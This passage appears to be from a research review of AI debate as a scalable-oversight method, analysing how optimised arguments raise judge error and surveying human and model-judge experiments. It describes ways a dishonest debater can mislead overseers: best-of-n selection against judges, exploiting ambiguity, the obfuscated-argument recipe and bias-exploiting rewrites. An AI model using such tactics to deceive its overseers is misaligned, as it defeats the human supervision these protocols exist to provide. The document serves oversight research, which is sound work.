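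Earlier AI safety work on quantilizers used the same inequality. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as the things a person might plausibly do, and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Jessica Taylor's proof that picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad apples.

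### Choosing the best of *n* arguments

An attacker is a person or model that produces optimised arguments in a test. An attacker can do this simply by drawing *n* candidate arguments from an ordinary source, such as a language model not trained against judges, and submitting the most misleading one.

Under this method, *C* is at most *n*. The attacker can submit an argument *x* only if it is among the *n* candidates. If each draw produces *x* with probability P(*x*), then *x* appears among the candidates with probability at most *n* P(*x*). The chance that the attacker submits *x* is therefore also at most *n* P(*x*), however the attacker chooses among the candidates.

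*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the exact ratio when scores never tie, which is *nF*ⁿ⁻¹, where *F* is the share of ordinary arguments that score no higher than the one in question. For the top-scoring argument, *F* is 1, so the ratio is *n*. With 16 candidates, an argument with the median score becomes about 2,000 times rarer, while the top-scoring argument becomes 16 times more common.

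Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of candidate arguments, and an attacker with *n* candidates can tell which ones will succeed. The attacker fails only if none of the candidates would mislead the judge, which has probability 0.98ⁿ. The attack success rate, the share of judgements that are wrong when the attacker argues for the wrong answer, is therefore 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Candidates per argument | Limit from the bound | Attack success rate |
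|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 32% | 28% |
| 50 | 100% | 64% |
| 200 | 100% | 98% |

The judge is equally accurate on ordinary arguments in every row. A study that shows people one ordinary argument per question would measure 98% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose from 200 candidate arguments per question could mislead the same people 98% of the time.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent. Fifty rewordings of a single argument are closer to one candidate than to fifty, so an attacker who generates them will do worse than 64%. Even without independence, the ratio can't exceed *n*, because the chance that an argument appears at least once can't exceed the sum of its chances in the separate draws.

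The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a successful argument before submitting it. Most attackers would have to rely on a surrogate judge, a language model that stands in for human judges when attacks are developed or screened. Suppose the surrogate flags 80% of the arguments that would mislead people and 5% of those that wouldn't. Because misleading arguments are rare, only about a quarter of the flagged ones are misleading. An attacker who submits a flagged argument at random succeeds about 24% of the time with 50 candidates, and more candidates can't raise that above 25%. If the surrogate wrongly flags only 0.5% of arguments instead of 5%, the limit rises to 77%. A low attack success rate may therefore be due to a poor surrogate.

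Finally, an argument that would succeed once must be likely to succeed again. Suppose the 2% consists entirely of random lapses of attention, which are equally likely with every argument. The attacker then has nothing to select, and the error rate stays at 2% whatever *n* is. Only systematic error lets selection work. (An attacker who may put all 50 arguments to the judge and keep any win does benefit from lapses, and is back at 64%. A protocol should therefore limit retries.)

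A test can distinguish these possibilities by having two people judge each argument separately. With 5,000 arguments and a 2% error rate, both people will be wrong on about two arguments if their errors are independent, and on about 100 if the errors come from the arguments themselves. The test checks whether errors are independent, as Holland and colleagues assume.

### When errors cluster in questions

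The calculation so far treats every question as equally vulnerable, but people may be easy to mislead on some questions and nearly impossible to mislead on others. If a fraction *p* of arguments would succeed on a particular question, the attack success rate on that question is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overall rate is the average of this expression over all the questions, which can be much lower than the rate calculated from the average *p*.

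In each row of the next table, 2% of all ordinary arguments mislead the judge. The attacker can recognise the misleading ones but can't choose the question.

| How the errors are spread | *n* = 1 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 50 | *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of arguments succeed on every question | 2% | 28% | 64% | 98% |
| *p* varies smoothly: below 1.4% on half the questions, above 10% on about one in 175 | 2% | 25% | 51% | 80% |
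| 20% of arguments succeed on a tenth of the questions, none on the rest | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Every argument succeeds on 2% of the questions, none on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

(The second row uses a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49.)

Testing one argument per question gives the same 2% error rate in all four situations. To tell them apart, researchers have to test several arguments on each question and report how the error rate varies between questions.

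Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed this effect in language models. Their data included jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request, on 159 requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts. Averaged over requests, this chance shrank much more slowly for most models, because a few requests had extremely low success rates per attempt. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such requests, and its average shrank faster. These attacks targeted models rather than human judges, but the averaging works the same way.

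Clustering helps the judge only if the dishonest debater can't pick the question. In recursive debate, the debaters influence which leaf question the judge sees. In the last row of the table, 2% of questions are hopeless and the rest are safe. A dishonest debater who can end the debate on any of 50 unrelated leaf questions will find a hopeless one 64% of the time. The earlier calculation applies again, with the debater selecting questions instead of arguments.

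### Natural and induced distributions

In the reweighting bound, P might be the natural distribution, while Q is the induced one. Irving warned that most of the induced distribution could fall within the small fraction of natural questions that judges get wrong. A test on natural questions would then find a low error rate, even though judges got most of the trained debates wrong.

The usual mathematics of training shows how a debater could end up in such a rare region. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the common methods as attempts to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Q(*x*)/P(*x*)) over the trained model's outputs. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each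 output by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the output's reward.

Suppose a debater is arguing for the wrong answer, a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and β is 0.1. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each winning argument relative to each losing one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If only one ordinary argument in 10,000 misleads the judge before training, 69% of the debater's arguments do so afterwards.

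A small KL divergence doesn't rule out a large increase in how common some arguments are, because it is an average. Choosing the best of 16 candidates produces a divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, by Beirami and colleagues' formula, and no argument becomes more than 16 times as common. Another model might draw 30% of its output from a set of arguments that originally made up 0.1%. Its divergence can be as low as 1.5, even though that set has become 300 times as common. To apply the reweighting bound, a developer needs the largest ratio of new to original probability, which can't be determined from the divergence.

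UK AISI raises a similar concern about guarantees from learning theory, which typically allow failures on an ε-fraction of cases. The theory treats these failures as randomly distributed over the data, but a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur.

One practical advantage of the induced distribution is that a developer can always sample from it, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown, as Irving notes. Once the debaters are trained, the developer can run them, record every case that reaches the judge, and draw a sample from those records. Testing judges on this sample makes P equal to Q and *C* equal to 1, so no reweighting is needed.

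The sample describes only particular debaters trained against a particular judge. If the developer trains them further, or teaches the judges to resist the arguments in the sample, the debaters may switch to different arguments, so the developer would have to sample and test again at each stage. This kind of test also can't begin until training has already rewarded the debaters for whatever persuaded the judge.

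Comparing samples from the two distributions can show that *C* is large, but it can't set an upper limit on *C*. Suppose one style of argument makes up 30% of the induced sample and doesn't appear at all among 1,000 ordinary arguments. With 95% confidence, its share of ordinary arguments is below about 0.3%, so it has become at least 100 times as common, but it could also have become a million times as common. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* points out that much of the statistical literature avoids this difficulty by assuming that the ratio has a known limit or that the ratio itself is known exactly. A developer who doesn't know what the debaters will learn can't make either assumption.

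### Can anyone measure ε?

Irving wants assumptions about human judges to be "verifiable via experiment". Wei Dai objected that an experiment can't measure how often people are wrong about questions whose answers nobody knows. In reply, Irving suggested comparing judges with better-resourced teams and setting ε by how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful.

Comparison with a better team measures disagreement. On a yes-or-no question, a judge who is wrong either disagrees with the team or shares its mistake. So if *d* is the rate of disagreement and η is the team's own error rate, then

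ε ≤ *d* + η.

An experiment can measure *d* but not η. Suppose judges disagree with the team on 1.5% of questions, always because the judges are wrong, and both give the same wrong answer on another 0.5%. The measured error rate is then 1.5%, but the true rate is 2%. If *C* is 50, the missing half a percentage point can add 25 points to the error rate under the debaters' distribution. Extra expertise didn't correct these shared mistakes, so a dishonest debater who exploits them is unlikely to be caught.

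How much this matters depends on the question. A team can run the sign-up program and see whether `form[3]` holds a password, so for that kind of leaf question η is close to zero and Irving's reply succeeds. The team has no similar way to check whether an unusual study design is sound, or whether a proposed safety measure will work on a more capable system. Irving claims only that a better team gives "some purchase" on ε in some cases, and adds that the developer would also need to know the distribution μ, which is hard.

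When researchers lack questions with known answers, they can create some, for instance by planting a password leak in an otherwise safe program. They then know the answers, but only to the kinds of questions that someone can create. Applying the result to questions that nobody can check requires assuming that judges are equally reliable on both.

In his other reply, Irving explains how a developer could find the error rate the protocol can tolerate. Under the Bob rejection rule, which lets Bob overwrite a limited share ε of the judge's answers, a larger ε protects against more judge error but makes true claims harder to defend. If useful work starts to fail at ε = 1%, the developer might choose 0.8%. The protocol then works as long as judges are wrong on no more than 0.8% of questions. Dai's original question was whether judges are that accurate, so this reply doesn't answer his objection.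 It still has some value, because a protocol that tolerates 0.8% is safer than one that tolerates 0.1% when the true error rate is uncertain.

Dai's other objection was that a broad μ lets Bob overwrite every answer relevant to one debate. His analogy was a debate about whether one computer program will ever stop, with ε measured over all programs. The objection depends on Bob choosing which answers to overwrite after he sees the question under debate. He does so in Irving's more detailed protocol, because the debate starts with the question and the copy of Bob that makes this choice comes next.

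The same difficulty affects ordinary tests. Suppose a test covers 10,000 programs, with the same number of leaf questions about each, and judges get 0.1% of the questions wrong. They might be wrong about every question on ten of the programs. Testing on a narrower distribution would reveal this, but each one needs its own sample and its own source of correct answers.

### What ordinary tests can establish

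An ordinary test, with no clever attacker, can refute an assumption about judges even when it can't confirm it. If a theorem requires a judge who makes no mistakes, a single error that people repeat shows that the theorem doesn't apply to them. If a protocol tolerates errors on 1% of questions from a stated distribution, and judges get 5% of a large sample from that distribution wrong, the protocol's assumption is false.

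Passing such a test is weaker evidence, partly because rare errors are easy to miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that tests of language models contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions, so a test can miss failures even when its queries come from the same distribution as those in use. If the *i*th query fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), which approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. A judge who errs once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes in a 1,000-case test, but will make about ten mistakes in 100,000 judgements during training.

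The reweighting bound makes the required sample larger. If judges make no errors on *m* independent cases, a researcher can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/*m*. Keeping *C*ε below 5% therefore takes about 60*C* error-free judgements. That is 3,000 judgements for *C* = 50 and 12,000 for *C* = 200, each on a case whose correct answer the researchers know. Thirty judgements on each of 100 questions don't count as 3,000 independent cases, because judges may all make the same mistake on a question.

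Repeated judgements give a good estimate of random error, which a developer can use to decide how many people to ask about each leaf question. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question as well as taking a majority answer. Rephrasing may help if the wording caused the error, but it won't correct a judge's false belief about how numbering works.

Ordinary tests can also compare two protocols on the same questions and arguments, but the ranking may not hold when an attacker selects the arguments. Suppose judges err on 2% of arguments under protocol A, always because the argument is misleading, and on 5% under protocol B, always through random lapses. Protocol A looks better in the test, but if an attacker picks from 50 candidate arguments and can recognise which would succeed, A's error rate rises to 64% while B's stays at 5%.

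The bound is most useful when the developer controls the amount of selection. Suppose a frozen model writes ten candidate statements and a separate program submits one of them to the judge. If judges were right on all of 3,000 statements sampled from the same model under the same conditions, ε is below about 0.1% and the error rate after selection is below about 1%. This holds even if the program selects the statement most likely to mislead the judge.

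The limit applies to a single selection. If a debater picks the best of four statements at each of six turns, the ratio for the whole transcript can reach 4⁶ = 4,096, and the test then gives no useful limit. Taylor found a related weakness in quantilizers, which MIRI says behave poorly in repeated games.

Training has no fixed number of candidates to count. In the ideal solution described above, with rewards between 0 and 1, no argument becomes more than e^(1/β) times as common, so β = 0.5 would give a *C* of at most 7.4. But actual training only approximates that solution, so a developer who relied on this figure would need evidence that no type of argument had become more than 7.4 times as common.

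## What the human debate experiments tested

Experiments on human judges differ widely in how hard anyone tried to mislead the judge. In some, a language model gave its best answer and was sometimes wrong. In others, researchers spent months looking for arguments that would fool a careful judge. The difference matters because a judge who rarely errs on ordinary arguments may err often on arguments selected to mislead.

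### Debaters who looked for weaknesses

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving staged debates between people at OpenAI. The debaters argued over questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. These questions require little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts, which the debaters had and the judges lacked. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

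The experiments began with free-form debates in which two sides took turns making statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many crowd workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments, or only one explanation. But the workers tended to rush. The researchers then used very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

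After that, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues gave up statistical comparisons. They looked for ways the dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and looked again. The 90% target is part of this approach. They wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, and a protocol can beat a baseline by a few points without giving honesty that advantage.

Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. They could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown. The honest debater was then left attacking the opponent's argument instead of presenting one, which seemed to go badly for the honest side.

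The team responded with a stricter format. Both debaters stated their answers and supporting claims at the same time, then objected to each other's claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. According to a summary posted with the write-up, the team let the dishonest debater choose that claim, to be conservative. The honest debater therefore had to be able to win on any disputed claim, much as a worst-case guarantee requires.

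The team also began to screen judges, because crowd workers from a second platform were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, which gave them judges who could follow an argument but not work out the answer alone.

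### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The stricter format exposed a new weakness. Debaters had about 250 characters to explain a concept the judge had never seen, so even honest debaters made ambiguous statements.

Suppose a debater falsely claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10. The debater splits this into the claims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but the debater has counted 5 in both halves.

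The same thing happened in the physics debates. In one about a floating iceberg with air inside it, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could include the air or refer only to the ice. When the air escapes, the displacement stays the same on one reading and increases on the other. The dishonest debater chose a meaning depending on which claim the opponent attacked. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably given the judge's limited attention.

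In the debate theorems, every leaf question has one right answer. But an ambiguous claim has a right answer for each of its meanings, and here a dishonest debater could choose the meaning after hearing the objection.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. With AI debaters, it would work like this:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
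2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack.
3. If the copy's answer conflicts with what the debater is now claiming, the opponent shows both answers to the judge.

In the example with primes, the opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10", the second half contains only one prime, 7, and the opponent attacks the claim about that half. If the copy includes 5, the opponent can point out that the two halves overlap.

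With debaters of unlimited ability, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The practical evidence is weaker. The team found cross-examination promising in several examples, but it relies on questioning a saved copy of a debater, which is impossible when the debaters are human.

They suggested two substitutes. One is to return to the earlier point in the debate whenever an answer surprises the opponent, which depends on both sides acting in good faith. The other is to keep a teammate outside the room who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of a term, the opposing team tries to distinguish the debater's definition from the teammate's, and wins if it succeeds. The researchers had not tested this version when they described it. A commenter pointed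 out that a side whose chance of winning had fallen below 50% could call for this challenge and guess.

According to UK AISI's cognitive science agenda, more recent human experiments haven't used cross-examination, and replicating its benefit with people is an open problem. An evaluator who finds that judges are highly accurate in debates without cross-examination should therefore check whether the dishonest debaters had a chance to exploit ambiguity.

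### Flaws that neither debater can find

The same project produced the experimental evidence for obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find and which prover-estimator debate was designed to handle.

Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and argues both that the claim is true and that it supports the answer. The debater then defends each of these in the same way. In formal logic, the recipe begins as follows for a false conclusion *F*:

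1. Choose a statement *A* that nobody in the debate can settle. Claim that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these is false.
2. To defend *A*, choose another unsettled statement *B*. Claim that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true.
3. To defend "*A* implies *F*", do the same with a third statement *C*.

There are now four claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. If the honest debater has to pick which half to dispute at every level, the chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024.

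An honest argument can look almost the same to a judge as a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each reached around 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The dishonest debater can reply that there is probably a mistake somewhere. At the final steps, one debater might give a claim a nearly 100% chance of being true and the other 96%. The judge would often need to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think that is unreasonable to expect.

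As far as the team could tell, they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, they replied that they had not done so systematically. The evidence is therefore one team's experience in one subject, but it does show that a skilled person can use the strategy in ordinary language.

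Ambiguity works because the judge accepts a shifting meaning, but an obfuscated argument can succeed even if the judge is right about every step that comes up, because almost all of those steps are true. This judge would get a perfect score on a test of isolated leaf questions. Testing whether anyone finds the flaw requires including an honest debater with realistic knowledge and time.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

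Between 2022 and 2024, most human experiments used reading comprehension instead of physics. The debaters had read a long story that the judge had not, and argued over which answer to a question about it was correct.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues first tested written arguments. People who knew the text wrote a convincing case for a correct answer and another for an incorrect one, and judges who had not read the full text saw both. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although selected extracts from the text did. In a second study the same year, the researchers added a round of counter-arguments, and judges performed about as well with the arguments as without them. The writers tried to persuade the judges, but each had at most two turns and could not press an opponent for an answer.

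Julian Michael and colleagues then used more skilled debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael recalls that they hired half of New York University's debate team. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and debaters could quote passages the system verified as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and their confidence matched their accuracy better in debates.

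One side of every debate argues for the wrong answer, so the 16% error rate for debate is also the attack success rate. In consultancy, the adviser argues for the wrong answer only half the time, so a 26% error rate could mean that judges were wrong in 52% of the consultancies where the adviser was dishonest and in none of the others. Reporting only the overall rate for consultancy omits the error rate with dishonest advisers, which matters most for safety.

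Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). To strengthen a debater, they had it generate several candidate arguments and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or any arguments. Michael highlights their finding that the judge became better at finding the truth as debaters became better at winning. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

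This is the best evidence for debate from these years, because accuracy rose even when the researchers selected for persuasive arguments. But they did so for both sides, which may help the honest debater more if the story contains evidence for the right answer. Their results therefore show what happens when both debaters improve together, but do not test a dishonest debater who searches for an argument that works against a particular judge.

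Average accuracy can also rise while judges get worse on some questions. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on each of 100 questions. With stronger debaters, their accuracy rises to 92% on 95 of the questions and falls to 10% on the other five. The average is now about 88%, but a debater arguing for wrong answers would win nine times out of ten if it could steer towards those five questions.

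### What a hidden text leaves untested

Researchers hide the story from the judge so that they can measure whether debate helps people supervise a more knowledgeable system. This requires questions that the judge cannot answer alone but whose answers somebody knows. In an approach called sandwiching, a non-expert judges with the system's help, and the researchers compare the result with an expert's answers. Such settings are hard to create repeatedly, but with a hidden story, anyone who has read it counts as an expert and everyone else as a non-expert.

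The judge in these experiments lacks information, whereas the judge of an advanced AI system may have all the information and fail to understand it. In the password example, suppose the judge understands the numbering but can't see the program. When Bob quotes the line, the judge immediately sees that he is right, but quoting it wouldn't help a judge who misreads `form[3]`.

Most people who can read a story will understand a sentence quoted from it. High accuracy on hidden stories is therefore mainly evidence that opposing debaters can bring the relevant facts to a judge's attention. It is much weaker evidence that the judge will understand those facts when they involve unfamiliar concepts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had also tried debates in which the judge saw only limited quotations from a text, but they chose physics instead, partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing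 to the judge.

Hiding the text can also make the task harder. A judge who can't search the story can't confirm that a quotation is in context, or that nothing elsewhere contradicts it. A dishonest debater can exploit this using only genuine quotations. So 84% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the accuracy of judges who see the full text.

The theorems instead assume that when a recursive debate reaches a leaf question, the judge has everything needed to answer it. An experiment to test this would give the judge a short, self-contained but difficult item, such as a few lines of code or one inference in a proof, and let a dishonest debater argue for the wrong reading.

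Results from questions without a hidden text are mixed. Michael notes that researchers at DeepMind found no benefit from debate on closed-book tasks such as science questions, but their judge was a weaker language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate without a hidden text raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%.

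### Judges who already believe something

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to what judges believe before the arguments begin. A reader of an unfamiliar story has no opinion about its plot, but a judge of an AI system may have strong views on the subject or trust the system because it is usually right.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested judges with mainstream beliefs and judges sceptical of those beliefs on contested factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. AI advisers argued for assigned positions. Judges were up to about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and those with mainstream beliefs gained the most. This extends the earlier results to judges who already have opinions, but not to optimised arguments, because the advisers were following instructions and had not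 been trained against these judges.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when judges know that a model is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 participants answered four difficult questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a language model that guessed exactly three of the four answers correctly. Half the participants first read a model-written argument for each of the two possible answers, in effect a one-turn debate.

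Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone scored 75%, so consulting people didn't improve on its accuracy. A bonus for good questioning had no significant effect on accuracy.

Participants answered 71% of questions correctly overall, but they did much worse when the model's guess was wrong. Each participant received one such question, and together they answered only 72 of these 192 correctly, an error rate of 62.5%, compared with about 18% on the other questions. In 20 of the 72 correct cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. An adviser that was always wrong would therefore mislead these people most of the time, even if its arguments were no better than the ones this model gave when it was simply mistaken.

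In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments in a one-turn debate were more accurate than the others on the questions that the model got wrong. However, the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate overall, so the arguments may have left them with misplaced confidence or doubt.

The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions over several weeks. They gave an initial opinion, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received research suggestions written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, about the same as if they had accepted every answer, since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

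The participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One, who had struggled with a legal question, explained, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Domain experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

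Errors also seem to have depended more on the question than on the judge. In the statistical model that Recchia and colleagues fitted to the probabilities, the variation between questions was about three times the variation between people. In the group without suggestions, the average final judgement corresponds to a probability of about 79% for the correct answer. This drops to roughly 61% on a question one standard deviation harder than average, and to about 73% for a person one standard deviation weaker than average. Choosing better judges from such a pool would therefore help less than knowing which questions mislead everyone.

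The researchers also re-examined a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Participants did best when they sent none. This fits a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy works with a model that is usually right but fails completely against one trying to mislead them.

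The wrong answers in Recchia and colleagues' experiments were a model's ordinary mistakes, not arguments selected to mislead, yet people accepted most of them in the first experiment. Human judges are therefore not reliable by default. But the experiments don't show what a full debate would achieve, because neither included an opponent who could reply to the wrong answer over several turns.

### Arguments rewritten to exploit a bias

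In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment designed to mislead judges in a controlled way. Language models debated who committed the crime in a detective story, before judges who had not read the story. Each side first described the case, then made its accusation, then replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to exploit one of four biases. They moved favourable information to a more prominent position, added length, used logical fallacies, or used professional-sounding jargon. They rewrote the correct side in half of these debates and the wrong side in the rest. Six language models served as surrogate judges. A rewritten debate passed if at least one model's judgment moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, the researchers generated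 it again.

They showed the resulting 68 debates to 369 people, one debate each. Rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose the side with the rewritten arguments. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

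The experiment shows that style can change verdicts even when the evidence stays the same. The 8.6-point figure probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do, because one model in six was enough for an argument to pass and the researchers didn't select the arguments that worked best on people.

In another respect, the experiment favoured the attacker. The opponent's statements were left unchanged, so the opponent could not complain about the jargon or point out the fallacy. When an audience member asked Michael whether rewarding debaters for winning would encourage manipulation, he replied that the opposing debater has to expose it, and that judges can refuse arguments that break agreed rules. Liu and colleagues' design removes the first of these defences, so it does not test whether that defence works.

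It also can't identify the most dangerous debate. The plan was for five people to judge each rewritten debate, and the wrong side received the rewriting in 32 of them. Even if each of these 32 misled exactly 40% of people, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one would mislead all five of its judges. A researcher would need to test that debate again on new judges to show that it was especially misleading.

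### From natural to optimised arguments

The table is ordered by how directly anyone selected arguments to mislead the judge, starting with a model's ordinary mistakes.

| Study | Source of the arguments | Result | What it adds to a worst-case claim | What it can't add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | A model's own answers, a quarter of them wrong; one-turn debates in one experiment | 192 and 106 participants; 71% and about 74% correct; 62.5% wrong where the first model's guess was wrong | Judges who trust a usually reliable model fail even without an attacker | How judges do when an opponent can reply over several turns |
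| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | Models told which side to argue | Debate up to about 10 points better than consultancy | The benefit of debate extends to judges with prior beliefs | A limit on errors when someone selects the arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | People who knew the text and wrote to convince | No gain from one or two turns | Showing both sides doesn't guarantee better judgement | Whether longer debates would fail as well |
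| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Skilled human debaters | 84% correct in debate, 74% in consultancy | Honest opponents can correct many errors caused by missing facts | Accuracy on concepts the judge doesn't understand |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Models whose most persuasive candidate arguments went to the judge, on both sides | 88% correct | Moderate selection on both sides need not reduce accuracy | The effect of selection aimed at making the judge wrong |
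| Liu and colleagues | Arguments rewritten to exploit biases and screened on six models | 369 participants; a shift of 8.6 points | Style alone can move verdicts towards the wrong answer | The success rate of a strong attacker, or of an opponent who can respond |
| Barnes and Christiano, with the earlier OpenAI work | People who searched for ways to win dishonestly and adapted to new rules | Working examples of ambiguity and obfuscated arguments, but no overall error rate | Counterexamples that a protocol must handle | How often such attacks succeed, or proof that no others exist |

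## Trying attacks on language-model judges first

Most arguments for a wrong answer fail to mislead the judge, so a tester has to try many to find the ones that succeed. Testing 50 candidate arguments on each of 200 questions, for example, takes 10,000 judgements. At ten minutes each, people would need almost 1,700 hours, which would cost about £28,000 at the average rate that Carro and colleagues paid people to judge a single debate. Using a language model as a surrogate judge makes a search of this size affordable. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models.

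Using models as judges also lets the tester replace a weak judge with a stronger one while keeping every argument the same, and put the same case to a model many times without earlier answers influencing later ones. It also avoids deceiving anyone during the search. But until someone tries the arguments on people, a successful attack shows only how one model behaves.

### The order of work

A test that starts with a surrogate has five steps:

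1. Choose a judge and a task with known answers that the judge can't reliably find alone, and record how often the judge is right without any arguments.
2. Optimise the debaters against this judge, by choosing the best of several candidate arguments or, for a stronger attack, by training on the judge's verdicts.
3. Keep an honest opponent and optimise it with equal effort. Without an opponent, the test measures consultancy.
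4. Measure the attack success rate on fresh questions. Otherwise the debaters may simply have memorised what worked on the old ones.
5. Show people the arguments that misled the surrogate, mixed with ordinary arguments for the same wrong answers.

None of the debate studies described below completes all five.

### Debaters that follow instructions

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used about 5 million model calls to compare debate with other methods on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and each of four models of different strengths served as judge. In some tasks the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, while in others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

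Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat it when the article was hidden, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the two middling judges little or no benefit. The weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with a debate than without one.

The attack in this study was mild. Each debater wrote four versions of every statement, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. This made debaters win more often but hardly changed the judge's accuracy. However, both sides had this help, and nobody selected arguments that had already misled a particular judge. Kenton and colleagues add that developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have weakened the debaters who had to argue for wrong answers.

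Their analysis of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong is more useful to someone planning an attack. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a reasoning mistake, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of these, the question could be read in two ways, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Human debaters at OpenAI had also exploited ambiguity, so model judges and people share at least this weakness.

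### Debaters trained against the judge

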